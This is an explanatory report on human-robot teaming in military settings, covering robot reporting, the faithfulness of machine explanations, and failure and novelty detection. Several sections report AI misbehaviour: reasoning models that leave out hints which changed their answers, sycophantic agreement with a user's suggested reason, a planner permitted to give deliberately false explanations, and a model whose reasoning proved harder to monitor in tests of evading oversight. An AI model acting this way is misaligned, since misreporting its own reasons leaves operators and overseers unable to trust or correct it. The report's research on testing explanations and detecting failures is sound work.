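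The Air Force later reported better results from the third trial. It said that 97 percent of the best software's options were viable, against 48 percent of those from human crews, who took around 19 minutes. The comparison favours the machines because it sets the best software against typical crews, and the Air Force was also judging its own programme. Still, if software can produce far fewer bad options than people do, reports will mainly need to help people find a few rare mistakes rather than improve ordinary plans. Mercado's agent erred in three of eight missions, so the experiment with it is a poor guide to how well reports help people find rare mistakes.

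People can also reject useful advice. The War Zone describes a DARPA test of AI assistants in fighter cockpits in which at least one pilot switched the assistant off before it could help because he was convinced it would put him in danger. Whether or not he was right, he could no longer receive its reports.

### What to send, and when

The evidence is strongest for tasks like Mercado's, in which a person compares a few plans and has information that the machine lacks. In these tasks, the machine should show the constraints it accounted for, the expected result and its uncertainty. Such a display may take a little extra time to use, which planners can usually spare. For a person who is watching several vehicles while looking out for threats, the convoy experiments support giving only one short reason for each suggestion.

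When a person cannot independently check a robot's advice, explaining the advice may do more harm than giving no explanation. A picture, a measurement or the age of the data would be safer than an argument, because the person can compare it with what they already know. This applies especially to identifying targets, where a confident explanation of why a lorry looks like a rocket launcher could lead a reviewer to mistake the lorry for a launcher.

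The evidence from drone crews and the effort of asking for information both favour a machine that reports without being asked when its plan changes or a teammate is about to need something. The search-and-rescue study does not prove that this improves results, and the missed targets in Lakhmani's study show that interruptions can hurt performance. A sensible compromise would be for the scout to send "Route blocked, stopped, waiting until 14:20" at once, make the measurements and the rejected ford available with one tap, and keep everything else for after the mission.

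No trial described here tested that compromise on tired soldiers over several weeks, with a machine that was nearly always right. Most of the experiments lasted an hour or two, and most participants in the search-and-rescue study were university students.

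## Whether a machine's account of its own actions is true

In the Minecraft study, a hidden researcher supplied the robot's explanations. A real robot's software has to produce its own account of what it did and why, and that account can be wrong even when it is fluent and convincing.

### Logs, summaries and reasons

A robot that stops at the bridge can give a log, a summary or a reason:

| Account | Example | How to check it |
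|---|---|---|
| Log | "14:10:03, speed 0, 50 metres from bridge, camera 2 overexposed" | Compare it with video, position data and other vehicles' records |
| Summary | "Reached the bridge at 14:10, found vehicles on it and stopped" | Compare it with the log, and look for omissions |
| Reason | "Stopped because the gap is too narrow" | Widen the gap, change nothing else, and see whether the robot still stops |

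A robot's log can be wrong. For example, if an enemy sends the robot false satellite signals, it will log a false position, though the error can be detected with another instrument. A summary can also omit important facts, such as a camera being overexposed, even when every statement in it is true.

A reason is harder to check because it implies something about events that did not happen. "Stopped because the gap is too narrow" implies that the robot would have driven on if the gap had been wider, and the sergeant could not confirm that even with perfect video. Researchers call an explanation faithful if it names what actually produced the action.

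Operators may not notice whether an answer comes from a machine's records or from a model of how it makes decisions. *A Natural Language Interface with Relayed Acoustic Communications* (2018) describes MIRIAM, a chat program for supervising underwater vehicles. MIRIAM looks up a vehicle's speed in the mission database, but it uses a separate, simplified model of the vehicle's decision software to explain why the vehicle did something. Both answers appear in the same chat window.

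### Reasons from a planner

A planner is a program that searches for the series of actions that will reach a goal with the lowest total penalty. It works from an explicit model, which includes a map and the conditions and penalty for each action, so engineers can trace its choice to a particular rule or penalty.

Suppose the robot's map showed three ways to the village: 10 minutes over the bridge, 20 minutes over a smaller bridge downstream, and 35 minutes by the ford. The robot has since found the first bridge blocked and the smaller one collapsed, so it heads for the ford. The sergeant's map still shows both bridges open, so the detour looks absurd.

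*Plan Explanations as Model Reconciliation* (Chakraborti, Sreedharan and colleagues, 2017) treats an explanation as a way to reduce the differences between the machine's model and the person's. In the paper, C(π, M) is the cost of plan π in model M, and C\*(M) is the cost of the best plan in that model. The ford plan costs 35 in both the robot's model and the sergeant's. No plan costs less in the robot's model, but the best plan in the sergeant's model costs 10. An explanation is a set of corrections to the sergeant's model, all taken from the robot's, that reduces the difference in cost between the ford plan and the best plan. It is complete when that difference is zero.

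If the robot says only that the bridge is blocked, the sergeant's best plan goes from 10 minutes to 20, so the sergeant would still ask about the bridge downstream. If the robot adds that the downstream bridge has collapsed, the best plan takes 35 minutes and the explanation is complete. The robot may also have found a locked gate on another road, but the shortest complete explanation omits the gate because it does not affect the choice.

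The differences can also be about what an action requires, not just about the map. In an example from the paper, a robot called Fetch has to tuck in its arm and crouch before it moves, or it may topple over. A person who doesn't know this would see the tuck as a wasted step, and the explanation corrects that mistake.

In a follow-up study, Chakraborti, Sreedharan and colleagues (2018) had 27 people play the commander of a rescue robot in a building where rubble had blocked some of the paths. When players asked for an explanation, the robot corrected their map, and most of them then judged correctly whether its plan was the best available. This shows that people can use true corrections. But the game contained no plans that would fail, and the corrections came from the robot's accurate map, so the study did not test whether people would notice false ones.

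The robot's best plans cost 5.5 units on average and needed 2.5 map corrections to explain. The robot could avoid explaining itself by choosing plans that already made sense on the player's map, but those cost 16 units.

A sergeant may prefer to ask about one alternative, such as "Why not the downstream bridge?" *Contrastive Explanations of Plans Through Model Restrictions* (2021) describes a planner that adds the person's suggestion as a constraint and plans again. It can then compare the new plan with the original, or find that no plan satisfies the constraint. The result is good evidence about the planner's choice because it comes from the same program that made the choice.

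A faithful explanation can still be wrong about the world. Suppose glare leads the vision software to measure a two-metre gap as 1.2 metres. The planner rejects the bridge because the robot needs 1.5 metres. If the robot reports this, it has given the planner's actual reason, even though the bridge is passable. A sergeant with a clear picture could correct the measurement. But if the glare had halted the robot directly, and the software had then produced a false explanation about a narrow gap, correcting the measurement would not get the robot moving.

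Designers can also allow a planner to give deliberately false reasons. *Algorithms for the Greater Good!* (2018) considers a detour that makes sense only after the person hears about several piles of rubble. The method normally requires each correction to agree with the robot's own model. Without that requirement, the planner could give a shorter explanation that contradicts its model. At the river, "the bridge has been destroyed" is shorter than an account of both bridges, and would get the sergeant to accept the ford. But the sergeant might pass it on, and headquarters might send engineers to replace a bridge that is only blocked by parked cars.

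### Reasons reconstructed afterwards

A learned controller is usually a neural network that converts sensor readings into actions. Engineers can record every number inside it, but none is labelled with a reason such as "gap too narrow". To get around this, they often train a second, simpler model to imitate the controller's choices and take the reasons from that model.

*Towards Explaining Autonomy with Verbalised Decision Tree States* (2022) describes a way to explain an underwater vehicle's decisions. The method trains a decision tree, a branching series of simple tests, on records of the vehicle's decisions and the actions that followed. During a mission, the software finds the path through the tree that most probably matches the vehicle's latest decision and turns that path into a sentence. The method works with any control software because it doesn't need access to that software's inner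 workings. But the tree is a substitute model, and *The Challenge of Crafting Intelligible Intelligence* (2018) warns that an explanation from such a model inherently differs from how the original system works.

A substitute model can match a robot's actions closely and still give false reasons for them. Suppose, as an invented example, that the scout's controller stops whenever glare is strong, whatever the width of the gap. Engineers record 100 approaches, and the robot stops on 20 of them. Most of the narrow gaps in these records are on a west-facing road that the robot uses in the evening, so 18 of the 20 stops are at narrow gaps. Of the 80 approaches on which it keeps going, 78 are at wide gaps. The rule "stop if the gap is under 1.5 metres" matches the controller 96 times out of 100, and a substitute model could easily learn it. Every reason the model then gave for a stop would be false.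 If its designers had left glare out of the data, it could never give the true reason.

Driving the robot up to a narrow gap at noon would expose the mistake, because the robot would not stop. More evening runs on the same road would not help. *Beyond Explainable AI (XAI)* (2026) makes a related criticism, that popular explanation tools such as LIME blur the line between correlation and cause. It adds that explanations can even highlight variables with no statistical relationship to the result.

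Software can at least show when more than one reason could explain an action. In a sample conversation in *Explain Yourself* (2018), an operator asks why an underwater vehicle is spiralling upwards. The program gives two possible reasons, a satellite position fix or a climb to a safe depth, each with medium confidence. When the operator asks again later, it gives the position fix with high confidence. Showing this uncertainty is more useful than making one confident guess, provided that somebody has checked how often "high confidence" answers are right.

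*A Surrogate Model Framework for Explainable Autonomous Behaviour* (2023) also lets operators of surface and underwater vehicles ask what the vehicle would do if its internal state were different. Here too the answer comes from a substitute model, but engineers can test it by putting the real controller into the same state in a simulator. The researchers drafted their first version of the decision tree after interviewing an expert from the company whose vehicles they were studying. That is a reasonable start for software that people designed, but there may be no expert who can explain why a controller that learned by trial and error acts as it does.

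### What DARPA's explainable AI programme found

DARPA's explainable AI programme ran from 2017 to 2021 with teams from universities and industry, according to XAITK, the website of the programme's software toolkit. *Explainable AI (XAI)*, a set of slides by programme manager Turek, lists three strategies. Some teams built models whose structure people could read. Others changed neural networks to learn more explainable features or generate explanations. The rest ran experiments on a finished model and inferred a simpler one from its behaviour, which is the approach behind the underwater vehicle's decision tree.

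Some of the resulting tools were most useful for finding faults. Guided Zoom, which compares the evidence behind an image classifier's decision with the evidence the classifier acquired in training, raised accuracy on pictures of aircraft from 87.5 to 88.9 percent. Another tool helped people find triggers that an attacker had hidden in a classifier, and they did better than the automatic detectors of 2020. In work like this, an explanation only has to suggest something that an engineer can test.

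About 12,700 people took part in the programme's user studies. Turek reports that they preferred systems that explained their decisions, and that explanations helped most when the AI was wrong, but neither finding shows that the explanations were true.

*Brittle AI, Causal Confusion, and Bad Mental Models* (Druce, Niehaus and colleagues, 2021) describes how a convincing explanation nearly misled the research team. The team had trained an agent to play Amidar, an Atari game in which the player covers a board while avoiding enemies. The agent would move towards an enemy and turn away at the last moment, apparently to dodge it. If so, it should have carried straight on when no enemy was there.

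The team's software could not produce sensible explanations of this kind because the agent did not react consistently to altered situations. After much debugging, the researchers began to suspect that the problem was the agent itself. They removed some or all of the enemies, marked parts of the board as already visited, and moved the player to new positions. The agent's score fell sharply every time, even though a board without enemies should be easier. It had memorised good moves for the situations it usually met, so "It dodged the enemy" was a plausible but wrong explanation of what it did.

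Agents can be less brittle than this. After training on 10,000 variants of a different game, one learning method could handle 90 percent of the variants it had never seen. The method the team had first used for Amidar handled 80 percent.

In a later study, Druce and colleagues had participants play a small StarCraft II battle with an AI helper that they could switch on or off. The researchers had rigged the helper to stop shooting under unusual conditions, such as when an enemy was in the bottom left of the map and the player had an odd number of marines. Explanations from a causal model of the helper improved the participants' understanding and their results. Some participants lured enemies out of the bottom left so that the helper would keep shooting.

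Others rejected correct explanations because no human would fail for such a reason, and preferred stories like "It is scared of the big enemies." How plausible a reason sounds to a soldier is therefore weak evidence of its truth, because the real reason for a machine's mistake may sound stranger than an invented one.

### Language models that narrate a robot's run

Liu, Bahety and Song (2023), in *REFLECT*, built a system that uses a language model to explain what went wrong in a robot's run. It works in stages:

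1. It converts pictures, depth readings, sound and the state of the gripper into short descriptions, such as "pot inside robot gripper" or "something drops".
2. It keeps the moments at which something changed, and separately notes how things stood at the end of each part of the task.
3. It asks GPT-4 whether the robot achieved each part. At the first failure, it gives GPT-4 the earlier events and asks for the cause.

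In one example, a robot tries to put a pot on a stove at 00:44 with nothing in its gripper. The system traces the problem to 00:36, when the robot dropped the pot on the way.

Liu and colleagues distinguished failures of execution, such as a dropped pot, from failures of planning, such as turning on the wrong burner. In simulation, human judges rated the system's explanations correct and informative for 88.4 percent of execution failures and 84.2 percent of planning failures. On a real robot arm, in a test with only 30 failures, the figures fell to 68.8 percent (11 of 16) and 78.6 percent (11 of 14). The system received perfect information about objects and their states in simulation, but on the real arm it had to recognise them itself, and errors in perception lowered the scores.

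A summary can omit the fact that explains a failure. When a language model condensed the sensor descriptions without the system's fixed stages, correct explanations of the arm's execution failures fell from 68.8 to 37.5 percent. One summary included the robot's attempt to pick up an egg and its empty gripper, but not the fact that the fridge was closed. Removing sound from the full system lowered the score to 50 percent. Missing sound could matter for other machines too. *I Can Tell What I am Doing* (2024) used REFLECT as a benchmark for its own narration system, and its robot had no microphone.

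REFLECT explains why a task failed, not why a controller chose an action. In the real-world recordings, a person drove the arm and acted out the failures, so there was no machine decision to explain. The system also assumes that only the robot changes its surroundings, and it is less effective with faults in low-level control. At the bridge, the people would be walking about, and the cause of a failure might be a faulty camera. Newer language models would probably reason better about the descriptions, but they could not recover facts the sensors missed.

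### Whether reasoning models state what moved them

Reasoning models are language models trained to write out intermediate steps before they answer. This reasoning looks more trustworthy than an explanation reconstructed afterwards because the model produces it while working towards the answer. To test whether the reasoning is faithful, meaning that it reports what influenced the answer, researchers ask a multiple-choice question with and without a hint, such as a note that the user favours option B. If the hint changes the answer, they check whether the written reasoning mentions it.

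In 2025, Yanda Chen and colleagues found that Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned hints that had changed its answer 25 percent of the time, and DeepSeek-R1 did so 39 percent of the time. In *Lie to Me*, Young (2026) ran a similar test on 12 openly available models, using 498 questions and six kinds of hint. The models' acknowledgment rates ranged from 39.7 to 89.9 percent. Training type and model family predicted the rate better than model size did. On average, the models acknowledged hints that flattered the user's opinion 53.9 percent of the time.

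The figures depend partly on how the cases are classified. Young notes that three ways of classifying the same 10,276 cases gave overall rates up to 12.9 percentage points apart. Even by the most favourable figure, the best model would leave some influences unmentioned.

A soldier would normally read the final message, not the pages of reasoning behind it. Using a keyword count, Young found signs that the model had recognised the hint in about 87.5 percent of the reasoning texts but only 28.6 percent of the final answers. Young suggests that the models systematically suppress the information. Some of the gap may come from ordinary condensing, since final answers are usually much shorter, but either way the soldier would not see what was left out.

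The problem also appears without planted hints. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) looked for inconsistencies in answers to ordinary questions. A model might answer yes when asked whether the ford is safer than the bridge, then yes again when asked whether the bridge is safer than the ford, with a different argument each time. Reasoning models were generally more faithful than other language models, but not entirely faithful.

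A newer model can be harder to check than the one before it. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (September 2026) stated that the written reasoning of its latest model, GPT-6 Astra, was harder to monitor than its predecessor's. Gizmodo quotes the model's safety card as describing a "substantial decrease", and notes that OpenAI researchers co-wrote a 2025 paper calling this kind of monitoring valuable but fragile. The finding comes largely from tests in which researchers told the model to evade monitoring, and OpenAI also found Astra less likely than its predecessor to break safety and security restrictions. OpenAI still concluded that developers need ways to audit a model besides reading its reasoning.

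None of these tests involved a robot, and a language model that plans a route may behave differently from one that answers exam questions. But a sergeant could easily give a hint by accident. If the sergeant asks "Did you stop because the gap's too narrow?", a model that tends to follow the user's opinion may well agree. Asking "What did your sensors show when you stopped?" gives the model less to agree with, and the sergeant can check the answer against the log.

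### People give false reasons too

Defenders of machine explanations can reply that people also give inaccurate accounts of their own actions and still work well together. *Explainable Autonomous Robots* (2021) points out that people often describe a thought process different from the one they used, and asks whether robots should be allowed to do the same. In a well-known example reported by the psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson in 1977, shoppers compared four identical pairs of stockings and strongly favoured the rightmost pair. None mentioned its position as a reason, and nearly all denied that position had affected their choice when asked.

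A teammate's stated reasons need not match the real ones perfectly, but human teams don't rely on stated reasons alone. A sergeant can check a scout's weak excuse against years of experience with soldiers, what the rest of the patrol saw, and how that scout has behaved before. Human errors are also familiar, since tired people miss things in much the same way. A machine might stop shooting for a reason that would never stop a soldier, such as an odd number of riflemen in the platoon.

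Robots that run the same software share its faults and can all give the same false reason for an action, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement among independent witnesses.

So the comparison with people mostly supports the handler view. It gives a team no reason to believe an explanation from a machine whose behaviour its members do not know. Machines do have one advantage over soldiers, which is that engineers can rerun a robot's software through the same moment thousands of times in a simulator, with a single detail changed.

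### How to test an explanation

A machine's explanations are reliable if they name the real cause across the range of situations in which people will use them. Testers can measure this only if they know the real cause, so they need to create it themselves, as in the StarCraft and hint experiments. For the scout, they could stage 100 halts caused by glare and 100 caused by narrow gaps, then count how often it gives the right reason for each.

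Testers should score the software's explanations separately for halts caused by narrow gaps and halts caused by glare. Suppose that in ordinary use narrow gaps cause 95 of every 100 halts and glare causes the other five. Software that always reports a gap as the cause would be right 95 percent of the time, yet wrong every time glare blinded the sensor. In the staged test, it would be right about all 100 gap halts and none of the glare halts.

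Testers can also change the cause the robot reports. If it reports stopping because of the gap, they widen the gap in the simulator and change nothing else. If the robot then drives on, the gap mattered. If it still stops, the reported reason may be false, or there may have been two causes, each enough to stop it. To find out which, testers would have to run the test again with only the glare removed, and once more with the glare removed and the gap widened.

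The tests should include successes as well as failures. Brookings' *The testing and explainability challenge facing human-machine teaming* describes a hypothetical targeting system that confuses two buildings and picks the wrong one, which happens to contain enemy fighters too. The mission succeeds, so nobody looks for the mistake. The tests would have to be repeated after any update to the controller or to the software that explains it.

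Even a thorough programme covers only the causes that somebody thought to plant. The Amidar team found memorised moves without looking for them, because its software kept failing to produce a sensible explanation and this prompted the team to test the agent. Software built to give a plausible reason every time would have hidden the problem.

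## Whether a machine can tell that it is surprised

Engineers can repeatedly test a robot in conditions they anticipate, such as low sun. On a mission, it may meet something nobody anticipated, and it will ask for help only if its software registers that something is wrong. *Characterizing Novelty in the Military Domain* (Chadwick, Chao and colleagues, 2023) describes a simulated strike in which the software doesn't register the problem. An AI agent controls a fighter that has to destroy an ammunition store while avoiding two missile launchers. It succeeds as long as the missiles have the range it is used to. When their range is longer, the enemy shoots the jet down, and the agent keeps sending more aircraft, which the enemy also destroys. A human commander would probably have suspected after the second loss that something had changed.

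### Why learned software can be confidently wrong

Suppose the scout's vision software sorts whatever is on a road into vehicle, person or vegetation. For each picture, a neural network gives every category a score. A standard formula called softmax then turns the scores into percentages that add up to 100, by raising e (about 2.72) to the power of each score and dividing each result by the total. If a market stall under a green tarpaulin scores 1 for vehicle, 2 for person and 6 for vegetation, the software reports 98 percent confidence that the stall is vegetation.

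That percentage only compares the three categories with one another. The network has no option for "none of these", so a poor match with people and vehicles raises the percentage for vegetation. A fourth category, "other", would help only if its training pictures had something in common with the stall. Training adjusts the network to give the right answers on its training pictures, but does little to limit its scores for pictures unlike any of them. The stall is green with a ragged outline, and the network may rely on those features to recognise bushes.

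Calibration does not solve the problem, because engineers can measure it only on pictures they already have. If only one picture in 10,000 shows a stall, the software could get every stall wrong and still look well calibrated.

### Other signs of trouble

Because of this, engineers look for warning signs besides the confidence figure, such as a failed prediction. If the scout's wheels turn but its position doesn't change, it is stuck, even if its training never included mud. *Foundational World Models Accurately Detect Bimanual Manipulator Failures* (2026) describes a related method for a two-armed robot, in which a model learns to predict the course of normal runs and its uncertainty serves as the alarm. The method distinguished failed runs from normal ones quickly enough for use on a working robot. The researchers left slow failures for future work. In these, each moment looks normal but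 the robot makes no progress on the task.

Predictions can also fail for harmless reasons, such as wind in the trees, and succeed when something is badly wrong. For example, a crowd standing still on a bridge is easy to predict.

Engineers also train several models on the same data, or take several answers from one model, and treat a wide spread of answers as a sign of doubt. Models trained on pictures of the same roads will mostly agree about those roads, but may well disagree about a market stall. The method misses mistakes that all the models share, which are likely when they have all been trained on the same pictures. Ren, Dixit and colleagues (2023), in *Robots That Ask For Help*, put the same question to a language model 20 times, with different examples in the prompt each time, and in some scenarios the model never chose the right answer.

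Repeated answers also take time. In *SAFE* (2025), a study of failure detection, one robot-control model took about 1.5 times as long to generate ten possible actions as to generate one, and another took 2.2 times as long.

*VLA-FAIL* (Seligmann, Gospodinov and colleagues, 2026) uses a check for inconsistency that takes less computation. Many robots plan a short series of movements, carry out the first few and then plan again, so each plan overlaps with the next. If successive plans keep contradicting each other, the robot is probably failing. This check adds almost no delay, but it can miss a robot that confidently stops or ignores an instruction, because that robot's plans are consistent.

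Software can also measure how far a scene lies from its training data. Seligmann and colleagues do this with the Mahalanobis distance, using the numbers that a network computes just before it chooses an action:

d² = (x − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (x − μ)

Here x is the list of numbers for the current scene, μ is their average over the training data, and Σ describes how much each number varies and which ones vary together. With a single number, d is how many standard deviations the scene lies from the average. With several, d is also large when the combination of values is unusual. If the training roads were either bright with short shadows or dim with long ones, a bright road with long shadows would have a large d, although neither its brightness nor its shadows would be unusual alone.

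But how unusual a scene looks does not reliably indicate how dangerous it is. A pink lorry may be unlike anything in the training data and still be easy to drive around, while a bridge with a cracked beam looks like any other bridge.

Finally, engineers can record many runs, label each as a success or a failure, and train a monitor to recognise the internal states that lead to failure. This comes closer to telling a supervisor whether the robot will fail, which they want to know more than whether the scene is new. But the monitor needs examples of failure, and some failures are too costly or dangerous to stage. A single label for a whole run can also mislabel the good actions within it. *Hide-and-Seek in Trajectories* (Park, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a robot that picks up a carrot correctly and then drops it. Labelling the whole run a failure trains the monitor to treat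 the good grasp as a mistake. Their method finds the moment when the warning score rises most sharply, and trains the monitor to give higher scores after that moment than before it.

A monitor trained on task success may also give no warning when a robot causes harm while completing its task. If the scout reached the village by pushing through the crowd, the recording could still be labeled "success".

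### Conformal prediction

Each of these methods produces a number, and someone has to decide how high it must be before the robot stops or asks. Conformal prediction sets the limit from past cases, so errors stay below a chosen rate. Ren and colleagues used it on robots that follow instructions in ordinary language. In one example, a person tells a robot to put the bowl in the microwave, but there is a plastic bowl and a metal bowl on the counter. A language model lists four possible next steps, the software adds "an option not listed here", and the model gives its confidence in each.

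Suppose the researchers know the right option in 99 past cases and will accept an error in 15 percent of new cases. To keep the arithmetic short, suppose also that the new case has only three options.

1. For each past case, they subtract the model's confidence in the right option from 1. A high score means that the model had little confidence in the right answer.
2. They put the 99 scores in order and take the 85th smallest, because (99 + 1) × 0.85 = 85. Say that it is 0.72.
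3. In the new case, the robot keeps every option that would score 0.72 or less, which means every option with a confidence of at least 0.28.
4. The model's confidences are 0.55, 0.31 and 0.14. Two options remain, so the robot asks the person to choose between them. If only one had remained, the robot would have gone ahead with it.

If the new case comes from the same source as the old ones, its score is equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the combined ranking. In 85 of those places, it is no higher than the 85th-lowest old score, so the robot keeps the right option at least 85 percent of the time. If the person always chooses correctly from the options the robot keeps, it ends up with the right plan at least that often.

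This argument holds even if the model's confidence is inaccurate. A poor model will have given the right options low confidence in the past cases, so the robot keeps more options and asks for help more often. Ren and colleagues saw this when they replaced Google's PaLM 2 with OpenAI's GPT-3.5, which was biased against options A and B. The plans were still right 87 percent of the time, but the robot needed help in 86 percent of cases, up from 67 percent.

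The guarantee allows confident mistakes. If the robot assigned its three options confidences of 0.90, 0.06 and 0.04, it would act on the first without asking, even if the second was right. The 85 percent target is also an average over all cases, so a robot that handled 90 routine cases correctly and got all ten unusual ones wrong would exceed it.

### What the robots achieved

For the real experiments, Ren and colleagues used 400 past cases and a slightly stricter limit, chosen so that the guarantee had a 99 percent chance of holding for the particular set of cases they had collected. Labelling the cases took about an hour and a half for tasks with one step and four hours for tasks with several. They then tested a mobile robot in an office kitchen, with a target of 85 percent:

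| Method | Right plan | Task completed | Asked for help |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conformal prediction | 87% | 76% | 67% |
| Adding options until their total confidence passes a limit | 87% | 75% | 81% |
| Never asking | 62% | 51% | 0% |

Asking for help raised the share of completed tasks by half, and the robot needed fewer questions with conformal prediction than with the simpler rule to get the same share of plans right. But it completed only 76 percent of its tasks, because the guarantee covers the choice of plan and not the movements that carry it out. The guarantee also holds only if the robot has correctly identified the objects in front of it and the person answers correctly.

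In another test, a robot arm sorted toy food over several steps. The researchers scored each sequence by its least confident step so that the guarantee would cover the whole task. The arm chose the right plan in 76 percent of trials, against a target of 75 percent, and completed the task in 74 percent. It asked for help at 58 percent of steps, and at least once in 92 percent of trials.

A robot that needed help with two out of three tasks would not save a platoon much attention. But the researchers deliberately made the instructions ambiguous, so a robot with clearer orders should ask for help less often.

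### When the guarantee no longer holds

The ranking argument holds only if the new case is exchangeable with the old ones, meaning that every ordering of the 100 cases is equally likely. Ren and colleagues met this condition by drawing their test cases and past cases from the same distribution. The instruction about the bowls was ambiguous, but the robot's past cases came from the same mix of ambiguities.

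A real surprise violates the condition. If the scout's 99 past cases are all junctions and empty roads, a crowd on a bridge comes from a different source, and its score could easily be higher than all the others. The robot might still ask for help if the model happened to divide its confidence among several options. But the calculation does not show that the 85 percent guarantee no longer applies.

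Later researchers used conformal prediction to set the alarm level for failure monitors and met the same limitation. They use successful runs to choose a level that no more than, for instance, 5 percent of new successful runs should exceed. This limits false alarms but doesn't guarantee how many failures the monitor will catch. *OGAM* (2026) states that the bound holds only for exchangeable cases. *SAFE* set the level on familiar tasks and tested it on new ones, and its monitors exceeded the chosen false-alarm rate in three of five sets of tests.

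In *SAFECAST*, Rajaprakash, Prajapati and colleagues (2026) tried to make the past cases more like the future ones by adding runs with clutter, distracting objects and reworded instructions, both when they trained the monitor and when they set its alarm level. This improved detection on a real robot arm that faced new objects, new tasks and different lighting. The scout's 99 cases could similarly include crowds, smoke and fallen trees. Armed forces should probably do this, since many surprises are foreseeable, but it would not restore the guarantee for surprises that nobody foresaw.

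### Why most alerts would be false

Even a good detector produces mostly false alarms when real surprises are rare. Suppose that 10 of every 10,000 moments on a mission are truly surprising, and that a detector catches 95 percent of these but also raises an alarm in 5 percent of ordinary moments:

| | Alert | No alert | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Surprising moments | 9.5 | 0.5 | 10 |
| Ordinary moments | 499.5 | 9,490.5 | 9,990 |

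The detector gives about 509 alerts, of which fewer than 10 are real, or about one in 54. If each moment lasts a second, the mission takes a little under three hours and there is an alert every 20 seconds. Catching every surprise would barely change the proportion of real alerts, but cutting the false-alarm rate from 5 percent to 0.1 percent would raise it to about half.

The sergeant would probably get fewer than 509 messages, because software can merge the 30 alerts in a row that one odd shadow can set off. Seligmann and colleagues average their consistency signal over time, because robots sometimes change plans during a successful run and only persistent changes suggest a failure. But averaging delays warnings, and it does not filter out a shadow that lies across the road all afternoon.

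Experiments can make detectors look more useful than they would be in the field, because failures are more common in experiments. In *FailureSpot* (2026), the three robot-control models failed in 19, 39 and 46 percent of their runs. The real-robot tests in *SAFE* used 30 successes and 30 failures for each task. With equal numbers of successes and failures, 95 percent of the alerts from the detector in the table would be correct, but the same detector would be right only once in 54 alerts when failures are rare.

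### DARPA's programme on novelty

DARPA's *SAIL-ON* page lists an adversary's surprise actions, changing weather and unfamiliar terrain among the conditions that AI handles badly. The agency started the programme (Science of Artificial Intelligence and Learning for Open-world Novelty) in November 2019. It was due to run until 2023, according to USC Viterbi's *Want to teach an AI novelty* (2020). *NovPhy* (2023) explains that the programme's researchers counted a situation as novel if it violated any assumption, stated or unstated, in the machine's model of the world. The range of the enemy's missiles in the simulated strike is an example.

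*Toward Defining a Domain Complexity Measure Across Domains* (2023) describes how one group of researchers invented novelties and another built the agents that had to cope with them. The separation matters because engineers who know which surprise is coming can build a detector for it. The novelties could affect objects, agents, actions, relations, interactions, rules, goals or events, and came in easy, medium and hard versions.

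Some of the tests used the board game Monopoly. *Integrating Planning, Execution and Monitoring in the presence of Open World Novelties* (2021) describes an agent that played series of 100 games against three standard opponents. At some point in each series, the evaluators introduced a novelty and kept it for the remaining games. An independent evaluator, funded separately by DARPA, gave the agent detection scores between 32 and 90 percent, depending on the novelty's type and difficulty. The best competing team scored between 3 and 90 percent.

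The agent's results show that detecting a change is different from coping with it. The agent won 76 percent of games when nothing changed. With the hard version of one type of novelty, its detection score was 48 percent and it won only 29 percent of games. With the hard version of another type, its detection score was lower, at 32 percent, yet it won 82 percent. Asking for help would have been worthwhile in the games it was losing and a waste of time in most of the others. These are early results from a game with a fixed board, and many more things can change on a road.

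The programme also aimed to hold a demonstration in a defence setting, according to *SAIL-ON*, a project summary from DOT&E, the Pentagon's operational test office. Chadwick and colleagues planned to add novelties to the simulated strike, such as launchers that start to move, civilian towns near the target, decoy launchers, and sensors that send false data. They would give an agent one point for destroying the target, half a point for aborting and nothing for failing.

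That scoring rewards an agent that recognises trouble and turns back, but it could also reward one that turns back too often. The tests therefore need some missions on which nothing important has changed. Chadwick and colleagues give a suitable case, a missile that flies 51 kilometres when the agent's model has a maximum of 50. This is new to the agent but will rarely matter.

### Robots facing tasks they have not seen

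Since 2025, much of the research on failure detection has used vision-language-action models, which turn camera images and written instructions into a robot's movements. People can give such a robot a task it never practised, but it often fails. *SAFE* puts typical success rates at 80 to 90 percent on familiar tasks and 30 to 60 percent on unseen ones, so the robot most needs failure detection to work when its task is new.

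That study used a robot arm and 13 tasks, such as closing a drawer, unfolding a cloth and putting a marker in a cup. The researchers trained their monitors on ten tasks and kept three for testing, then repeated this with different choices of tasks. They measured the results by ROC-AUC, the chance that a failed run gets a higher warning score than a successful one. An ROC-AUC of 50 percent is no better than guessing.

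| Warning signal | Familiar tasks | Unseen tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Monitor trained on successes and failures | 86.8% | 64.2% |
| Distance from earlier successes and failures | 80.4% | 60.3% |
| The control model's own confidence | 59.2% | 53.5% |
| Consistency of successive plans | 45.2% | 38.0% |

The rows for distance and confidence show the best of several versions. Even so, the model's confidence was only slightly better than guessing on unseen tasks, and the consistency check was worse than guessing. A similar check worked well in most of Seligmann and colleagues' tests, but those robots had practised the tasks.

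A score of 64.2 percent covers every possible alarm level, so it is not a detection rate. As a rough guide, suppose the warning scores of successful and failed runs follow bell curves of equal width. An alarm level that stopped 5 percent of successful runs would then catch about 47 percent of failures on familiar tasks, but only about 13 percent on unseen ones. The detector in the false-alarm calculation was far better, catching 95 percent.

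The results were better in simulation, where the trained monitor averaged 81.4 percent on familiar tasks and 78.0 percent on unseen ones. The researchers suggest that the real tasks were more varied, so their failures had less in common. That is a bad sign for military use, where failures would presumably vary even more.

Park and colleagues found a similar weakness in measures of distance. They report balanced accuracy, which averages the share of failures caught and the share of successes not flagged, so guessing again scores 50 percent. In simulated tests with a control model called OpenVLA, the Mahalanobis distance scored 67 percent on familiar tasks and 51 percent on unseen ones. Their own monitor outperformed every alternative they tested and beat the strongest monitor of its kind by up to 11.7 percentage points.

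*Decoding Task Progress from VLA Representations* (2026) argues that distance measures memorise the training tasks, and that trained monitors transfer poorly from one kind of disturbance to another. It proposes estimating task progress from the control model's internal representations. This might catch the slow failures that a prediction-based alarm can miss, such as when a robot repeats the same normal-looking movement without making progress.

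Even the improved methods can do worse than an alarm that always rings. Rajaprakash and colleagues scored monitors on the real arm by F1, which combines the share of failures caught with the share of alerts that were real. With one of their two control models, their full method averaged 0.54 over a range of alarm levels, while a constant alarm would have scored 0.73. With the other model, their method scored 0.81, against 0.77 for the constant alarm. The constant alarm did so well because more than half of the test runs failed, and it would be useless on a mission where nearly every run succeeds.

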